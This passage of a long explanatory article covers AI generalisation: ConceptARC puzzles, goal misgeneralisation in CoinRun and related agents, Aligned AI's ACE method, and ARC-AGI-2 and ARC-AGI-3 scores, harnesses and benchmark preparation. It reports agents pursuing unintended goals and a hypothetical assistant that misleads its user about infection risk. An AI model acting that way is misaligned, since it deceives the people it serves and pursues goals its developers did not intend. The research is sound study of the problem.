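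The researchers also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but failed another test of the same rule. Its answer matched its own program only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost inevitable, because a wrong answer has to contradict a correct program, but it does rule out that the model had misunderstood the rule and applied its misunderstanding consistently.

The models passed all five tests for only 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that they can't have seen in training. At least one team member other than the author had solved each puzzle in the standard form, but nobody measured how often people pass all five tests. Most of the models ran with little time to reason, and companies have released stronger ones since.

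Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations again in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Their program builds each puzzle from a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it can combine "turn green" with "inside the rectangle" or with "above the line" to make different puzzles. They produced 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of puzzles and all ten right in 23%.

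If the model had either fully grasped each rule or missed it altogether, it would have solved all ten grids in 63.5% of puzzles and none in the rest. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The real figure lies between these, so the model seems to have partly grasped many rules. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and worst on counting (33%).

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen represents the puzzles internally. They took one puzzle, a second that shared some property with it and a third that didn't, and checked which of the two had a representation closer to that of the first. Chance is 50%. Puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, were closer 73% of the time, and puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", 64.5% of the time. The model therefore has some representation of actions that carries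 over between quite different puzzles. Nobody has yet altered this representation to see if the answers change, so it is unknown whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

More examples made a large difference. A network with only 18 million weights, trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4%, more than any of the language models, and got all ten grids right in 58% of puzzles. People solved most of the original ConceptARC puzzles after seeing two to four examples.

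## What happens when a skill transfers but the goal does not?

A classifier shown an unfamiliar picture is either right or wrong. An agent that acts over many steps can also fail by keeping all its skills in a new environment but using them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers first demonstrated this in simple video games that OpenAI had built to measure how much training an agent needs before it can play levels it has never seen.

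### How many levels does an agent need?

For years, most researchers trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so a high score could mean that the agent had memorised them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues separated memorisation from skill that carries over to new levels. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program builds each level from a random number. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of levels, then played new ones without further training.

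The table shows the percentage of levels they solved, for a simple network and a deeper one.

| Levels in training | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
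| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The deeper network had to train on many thousands of levels before it did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In a maze game from the same paper, the performance gap between familiar and new mazes closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

An overlapping OpenAI team then built Procgen, a set of 16 such games that includes CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. Most agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

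These tests measure what Chollet calls local generalisation, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. They also have the same weakness as the held-back photographs of cows on grass. The coin was at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, including the test levels, so nobody could tell from a perfect score whether an agent was looking for the coin or just running to the right.

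### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels with a coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which a system stays skilful in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In a *capability failure*, the skill itself breaks down. Langosco and colleagues illustrated a capability failure in a talk by changing the contrast of the CoinRun image, which corrupts what the agent sees. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it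 collected the coin.

To make "pursues a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first, p_agt, is the probability that an agent seeking a reward would take this path, averaged over possible rewards R. The second, p_dev, is the same probability averaged over mechanical rules d that have no goal. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each reward or rule. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small grid world, a program that went to the goal's old location fitted the goal-seeking explanation about eight million times better than the mechanical one. Another program, which got stuck when its starting point changed, had only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The calculation is impractical in larger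 environments. It also concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the agent represents a goal internally.

The CoinRun agent may not have had one definite goal. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was higher on the near side. Neither part had learned to value the coin, since the actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall.

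In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe its reward. The agent's skill made its score worse than random movement would have, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

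Shah and colleagues also add to the definition a requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They test this provisionally by asking whether a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough for it to do so. Without this requirement, an agent that could no longer recognise coins would count as having the wrong goal.

### Why a few exceptions can be enough

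When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin and runs right misses 40% of randomly placed coins, it loses its reward in only 0.8% of all training levels, so very few failures corrected the agents' behaviour.

This is easier than the cows and camels problem, where the background rule was more accurate in training. In CoinRun, "get the coin" is never wrong, so every exception supports it. But the exceptions have to be different enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner, and agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

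*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies similar mazes, in which a level editor usually puts the cheese in one corner. As the title indicates, it minimises the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is greatest. Both remedies require somebody to include levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and to give the correct reward in them. Developers can do that for coins and cheese, but they can't list every feature that happened to stay constant in training.

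### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has worked on the case where the new levels come without any reward. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses *model splintering* to mean that the concepts defining a goal stop fitting the world, and *concept extrapolation* to mean extending those concepts to the new conditions. Physicists did this for energy when relativity replaced Newton's theory. Some concepts have more than one successor. "Hot", for example, once covered both a physical quantity and a feeling, which science now treats separately.

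The old data alone can't settle which successors matter, because too many rules fit it (as with "grue"). In Armstrong's example, a program is given a picture of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", and a similar picture of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could equally well use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one would give it a reason to treat the two digits as separate features, while pictures that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another would give it a reason to split the pictures differently.

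Aligned AI's method, the *Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation* (ACE), uses unlabelled data in this way. In one test, every smiling face in the labelled pictures had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue bar. A network would normally learn the colour, which is much simpler than an expression. According to Armstrong, ACE produced one classifier for expression and another for colour. ACE didn't determine which of them the labels were supposed to describe.

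In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the coin problem. Their agent first learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward and recording the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with those from the first levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

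A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. Another version showed a person two pictures, one that scored highly under each candidate, and the person chose the picture with the coin. This choice gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
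|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The first row is high because many coins lie on the way. Ordinary training added 3.6 percentage points to it, and ACE with one answer added 16.2. The agents' behaviour is also evidence that ACE changed the goal. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the final wall indefinitely, leaving the coin behind, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

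One answer was enough because the two pictures directly represented the rival goals. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which presents a similar method called DivDis, calculates how many labels would guarantee the right choice if the labelled examples were random:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

N is the number of candidates, Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two, and δ is the allowed chance of choosing wrongly. If two candidates' error rates differ by 50 percentage points, it takes about 35 labels to be 95% sure which is better.

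The prudent version needs no answers, but when it can achieve only one of the goals, averaging the rewards doesn't help it choose, because getting only the coin and reaching only the right-hand end both score one half. Armstrong has also suggested adding the logarithms of the rewards, which would heavily penalise any plan that completely neglects one goal.

### How strong is the evidence for ACE?

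The full title of the 2023 paper overstates the result by saying that it solves goal misgeneralisation. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses were due to a wrong goal and how many to monsters and lava. They tested only one game, with two obvious candidate goals. Because the agent explored the new kind of level before its test, it faced a domain adaptation problem, which is easier than domain generalisation.

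They also called ACE "proprietary" and did not explain how it forms its candidates, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the paper. No other group appears to have replicated the CoinRun result.

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the loss function for a version of the method, which was marked "patent pending", in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They tested it on image and text classifiers, not on game-playing agents.

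Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, while the unlabelled pictures include some cows on sand and camels on grass. ACE trains two classifiers together, and both must give the right answer on the labelled pictures. For each unlabelled picture x, it also calculates

p₁(cow | x) · p₂(camel | x)

which is the probability that the first classifier answers "cow" and the second "camel". It selects the k pictures with the highest values and trains the classifiers to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the opposite disagreement, then recalculates and repeats.

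Suppose the first classifier gives a picture of a cow on a beach a 60% chance of being a cow, and the second gives it 45%. The product is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 for the first classifying it as a cow and the second not, and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for the reverse. The picture is therefore more likely to be selected for the first case, and training then widens the difference between the two predictions. With luck, one classifier ends up relying on the animal and the other on the ground.

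Developers set k by guessing the minimum share of new pictures in which the two concepts disagree. In a batch of 64, a minimum of 50% means selecting 16 pictures for each direction of disagreement, and a minimum of 10% means three. If the guess is too high, ACE forces the classifiers to disagree about ordinary pictures. If it is far too low, ACE may barely separate the classifiers. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-affected group was 70.9% with the higher minimum, 53.9% with the lower one and 51.1% with ordinary training. DivDis scored 67.7%, so it achieved most of the gain that ACE made with the higher minimum.

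Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the setting without labels, but they used the test results to help choose its threshold. They also acknowledge that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither has learned the intended concept. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a study of DivDis and another method of this type, found both highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. This is a serious limitation for an agent, whose unlabelled data depend on where it goes. If it never explores a level where the coin and the right-hand end are in different places, it has no data that distinguish the two.

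### Would an agent that can do science correct its own goal?

One argument from discussion of ACE is that goal misgeneralisation should become less dangerous as AI becomes more general. To do science, a system has to notice when its model of the world breaks down, work out which hypotheses still fit the evidence, and design experiments to choose between them. The first time such a system saw a coin in the middle of a level, it should realise that "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit its past rewards equally well. It should give them roughly equal probability, then try both or ask somebody. If it asks someone who is right 90% of the time and the answer is "get the coin", the probability of that goal rises from 50% to 90%. A second, independent answer that agrees raises it to about 99%.

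By this argument, a system with this ability will correct its own goal. A system without it can't do science either, so it can't improve itself and is less of a threat, unless it controls weapons or is extraordinarily persuasive. If the argument is right, it supports the view that robustness is a step toward general AI, since the same ability would keep a system's theories and goals working in new environments. The argument would also apply to games where the player has to work out what counts as winning, such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

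The first difficulty is that an agent can notice an ambiguity and still not know which goal its developers intended. In Armstrong's test levels the agent received no reward, so it couldn't have found out by trying both goals. A system that knew a lot about people could make a good guess at what the developers wanted, because coins in platform games are usually there to be collected. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model to provide such guidance.

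Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent has generalised wrongly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the developers cared about colour or shape, and they may never have considered the question. Concepts such as human flourishing are harder, because people disagree about how to apply them to new situations, and a system may not be able to ask what people meant by simply showing them two pictures.

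The second, more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the system treats its past rewards as evidence about a goal it wants to identify. An agent that has learned to run to the right has no such aim, so discovering what the developers meant need not change what it does. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that booked restaurant meetings for a user, Alice, before the Covid-19 pandemic and learned the goal of getting her to restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows she would prefer a video call, but it still suggests a restaurant and misleads her about the risk of infection to persuade her to go.

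The assistant is hypothetical, and the agent that followed the wrong partner past the spheres may have been too limited to learn from its falling reward. But the same point holds for any agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is valuable. Scientific ability improves the model of the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better model of the world can make matters worse if the model of value is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

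Systems that follow written instructions support the argument better, because working out what an instruction means is part of the task. But developers can't tell from rewards alone whether a system acts on what they meant or on something that always coincided with it in training.

ACE's designers built it to search for rival rewards and have a person choose one, and they trained the agent on that reward. The agent didn't have to want to resolve the ambiguity itself. ACE's success in CoinRun is therefore evidence that developers can correct a goal in this way, but not that a more capable agent would do so on its own.

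## What do tests in unfamiliar puzzles and games measure?

In Armstrong's CoinRun experiment, the agents had practised the game before the researchers moved the coin. In the ARC-AGI tests, a series that Chollet began in 2019, each puzzle or game has its own rules, which the player has to work out from a few examples or by trying moves. The tests are therefore meant to measure success on new tasks, not just in new surroundings.

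Scores on the second and third tests in the series rose from almost zero to nearly 100% between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. This could mean that AI systems now adapt to new rules, but it could also mean that companies trained their models on similar tasks or that engineers designed good software around the models.

### Grid puzzles with a few examples

The original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, usually show three example pairs of grids, and the solver has two attempts at a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different logic and requires only ideas that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as objects and simple arithmetic. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. People take about five minutes to solve each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

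Published puzzles can end up in training data, so the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, keeps two sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles hidden. It uses the *semi-private* set to test companies' models over the internet. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some puzzles may leak. It uses the *fully private* set for its yearly contest, in which entries run offline.

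The human score of 100% that reports often cite means only that every puzzle is solvable. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept the puzzles that at least two people solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average person's accuracy as 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2's. Skill at the first test evidently did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified ARC-AGI-2 scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a harness from the company Poetiq, up from 31% without the harness. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

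Contest entries have much less computing power, but their scores rose too. The winning score on the fully private set was 24.03% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85%.

The first contest, in 2020, used ARC-AGI-1, and the winner scored about 20% with *program search*, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one turns every example input grid into the matching output grid. In 2024, the score reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a neural network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before the network answers. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, combined test-time training with computer-generated practice puzzles.

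Learning at test time can work with very little preparation. A network called CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half and solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the network only had to recombine familiar ones.

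In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles using program search without any neural network. A combination of their method and the 2025 winner's scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

By 2026, language models could write the programs themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

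### ARC Prize's warning about its own puzzles

Chollet and colleagues warn that *knowledge-dependent overfitting* may have raised scores on the grid puzzles. A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but offers less protection if they closely resemble the public ones. ARC Prize's paper on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a company could exploit this resemblance by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle may contain little that the model hasn't practised.

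Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had clearly learned from ARC data, which is unsurprising since many of the puzzles are public. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure how much the data helped or tell whether companies intended it to.

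### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has up to five keys to press, and can also undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

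The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also checked the games against one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and divided the rest equally between a semi-private and a fully private set. The launch paper describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Under either description, scores on the public and semi-private sets are not interchangeable. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the launch paper's description.

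### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once and without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. That is the basis for ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games. The table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

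The score compares an agent's actions with those of the people who completed the same level. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions those people took. If the agent takes a actions, its level score is

S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning. The game score is an average across levels, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.

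Here is an invented example for a game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.9, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 32.7% for the game. If it had matched the baseline on levels 3 and 4, the weighted average would be 67.7%, but an agent that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The score for the whole test is the average over all games.

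Squaring the ratio makes the score very sensitive to wasted moves. An agent that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score 7.7%, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score 63%. A forum user, momom2, objects that ARC Prize chose a metric that guarantees high human scores and penalises anything below them. The objection is fair for the headline comparison of 100% for people with less than 1% for AI, since OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. But the early models also failed to complete most levels, so they would have scored low under any reasonable formula.

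### How models failed in spring 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, at 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. That spring, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why these scores were so low, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two newer models playing the public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors.

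The most frequent failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude had found the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had seen the paint pour by its sixth. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves testing Breakout's rules. Its training had led it to draw an analogy based on appearance, much as the cow classifier's training had led it to associate cows with grass.

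The third error was to win a level for the wrong reason. In one game, Claude mistakenly treated clicking as a way to teleport its character, but still completed the first level in 37 actions because the mistake happened not to matter there. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes. Claude kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first success was weak evidence of understanding, as are correct ConceptARC answers based on an unintended rule, but the error became clear in the later levels.

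The two models also differed in a way their scores don't show. Claude tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but often didn't commit to any of them.

### Memory between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July was a large improvement, but OpenAI suspected that the official harness was lowering the model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time, using only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

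OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced older material with a summary. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that comparing models fairly requires a standard set-up without company-specific settings.

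ARC Prize has since reported results for two harnesses. In the *standard harness*, which is the same for every company, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* uses each company's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The table shows the main scores on the semi-private set.

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
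|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Karten reports the June score in *Continual Harness*, and Faisal reports most of the later ones. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, where the figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their provider-adapter scores.

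Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that combines the effects of a new model and a new harness. Within the standard harness, the score rose by 55 percentage points in about two months, which the harness can't explain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also isolates the effect of the harness. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter, a difference of 36 points.

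More reasoning also made the standard runs cheaper. Astra's run cost about $48,000 at medium effort, where it scored 38.6%, and about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer actions to finish the games.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a result that is harder to interpret. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so the improvement probably came mainly from how the adapter handles the record of the game. The score also suggests that Astra had already learned in training how to explore such games, since it could do so without much deliberation.

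### Writing a game's rules as a program

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra built compact *symbolic world models* of unfamiliar games. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. A player with such rules can predict what a move will do before making it, which saves actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

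Some developers had already designed harnesses that make a model do this. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the objects, compares the predictions with everything that has happened so far, and revises the program when they don't match. Once the program works, the model uses it to plan its actions.

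Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include some second attempts. If a game's score was below 80, Schema played it again with a stronger model or setting, and the better result counted.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a simpler harness with a similar idea. The agent must predict the result of each batch of actions, so each batch also tests its theory of the game. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with this harness and 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. Claude Opus 5's score on the public games rose from 30% to 100% with AVO, another NVIDIA system. NVIDIA presents this as evidence that performance depends on the design of the whole system as well as the model's ability.

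Perfect scores on the public games are weak evidence of adaptation, however, because developers can study those games in advance. To make this point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes another system that writes rules as programs, acknowledges that only the private games can show whether the system's tools work generally or have indirectly adapted to the public games.

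The contest provides such a test, and Tufa Labs won it in December 2026 with 72.56% on the fully private games. When Tufa Labs led the contest in June, ARC Prize described its entry as a small open model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. Tufa Labs had found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that the model did better when it could improvise.

Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code, and test their ideas with short series of actions. The system doesn't use test-time training, so its weights don't change in response to the test games. Everything it learns about a game is in those files and in the text it is working from.

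### Adaptation, preparation or a good harness?

How much of a score should be credited to the harness depends on what the harness contains. The provider adapters are not specific to the games. They preserve what the model has already worked out, just as people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Scores with the adapters are therefore better for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but its scores also depend on how well a model writes useful notes for itself.

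Schema and the NVIDIA OO harness contain more human guidance. They direct the model to treat a game as a set of hidden rules to discover by experiment, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Part of the credit for their scores belongs to the engineers, by the standard Chollet applies to anything a system's designers prepared for in advance. But the advice to write down a theory, test it and revise it is useful far beyond grid games, so a harness that offers only this advice may help a model to adapt while still leaving it to work out each new environment itself.

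Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested whether the harnesses worked on the other games. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model search its history with code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The launch paper takes this as clear evidence that success with such harnesses does not transfer to unseen games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% is a case of successful transfer, and the experiment shows only that transfer was unreliable.

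It is harder to rule out that the companies prepared their models for the test. ARC Prize tries to limit its official results to models that nobody has prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect their training data. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing the hidden games. The model would learn to press each key once and look for objects that move, and it would learn that later levels add a complication.

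The pattern of scores fits the narrower view of robustness. Models did very badly when each new test appeared, then improved quickly once developers had examples of the format. But models also improved at many other tasks over the same months, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish general progress from preparation for the test.

Preparation also can't supply the rules of a particular hidden game, so Astra still had to discover them. On most levels it took fewer actions than the median person. This is real adaptation, which the camera-trap classifiers did not show. But the games all belong to one family, with the same kind of screen, the same few controls and a first level that serves as a tutorial. A stronger test would give the same models unfamiliar rules in a very different format, without time for companies to prepare. If the models lost their advantage over people, that would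 show the advantage had depended on the format.

### What the tests leave out

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the grid puzzles each have a single correct answer and don't require exploration. ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration but keeps other simplifications. The game doesn't change while the player thinks, and a level ends when the player wins, so an agent with the wrong goal finds out that it isn't making progress. The CoinRun agents in Armstrong's test levels received no such signal. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore little evidence about whether an agent would pursue the goal its developers intended where nothing confirms success.

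The score also measures only part of learning efficiency. Chollet's definition includes both what a system knew beforehand and the experience it needs, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. Two models that take the same number of actions get the same score, even if one has practised on a million similar games and the other has never seen a game.

The score also excludes the cost of a run, which ARC Prize reports separately. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $130 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished.

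The games are designed to require no language, specialist knowledge or cooperation with other people. Most take a person only a few minutes, so they don't test whether an agent can keep learning for weeks or cope when familiar rules change without warning.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The first scores will be especially informative because developers will have had little chance to prepare for the format. In December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The new test may depart from that standard, because most people also find it hard to come up with genuinely new ideas.

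## How far do current models reach beyond their training data?

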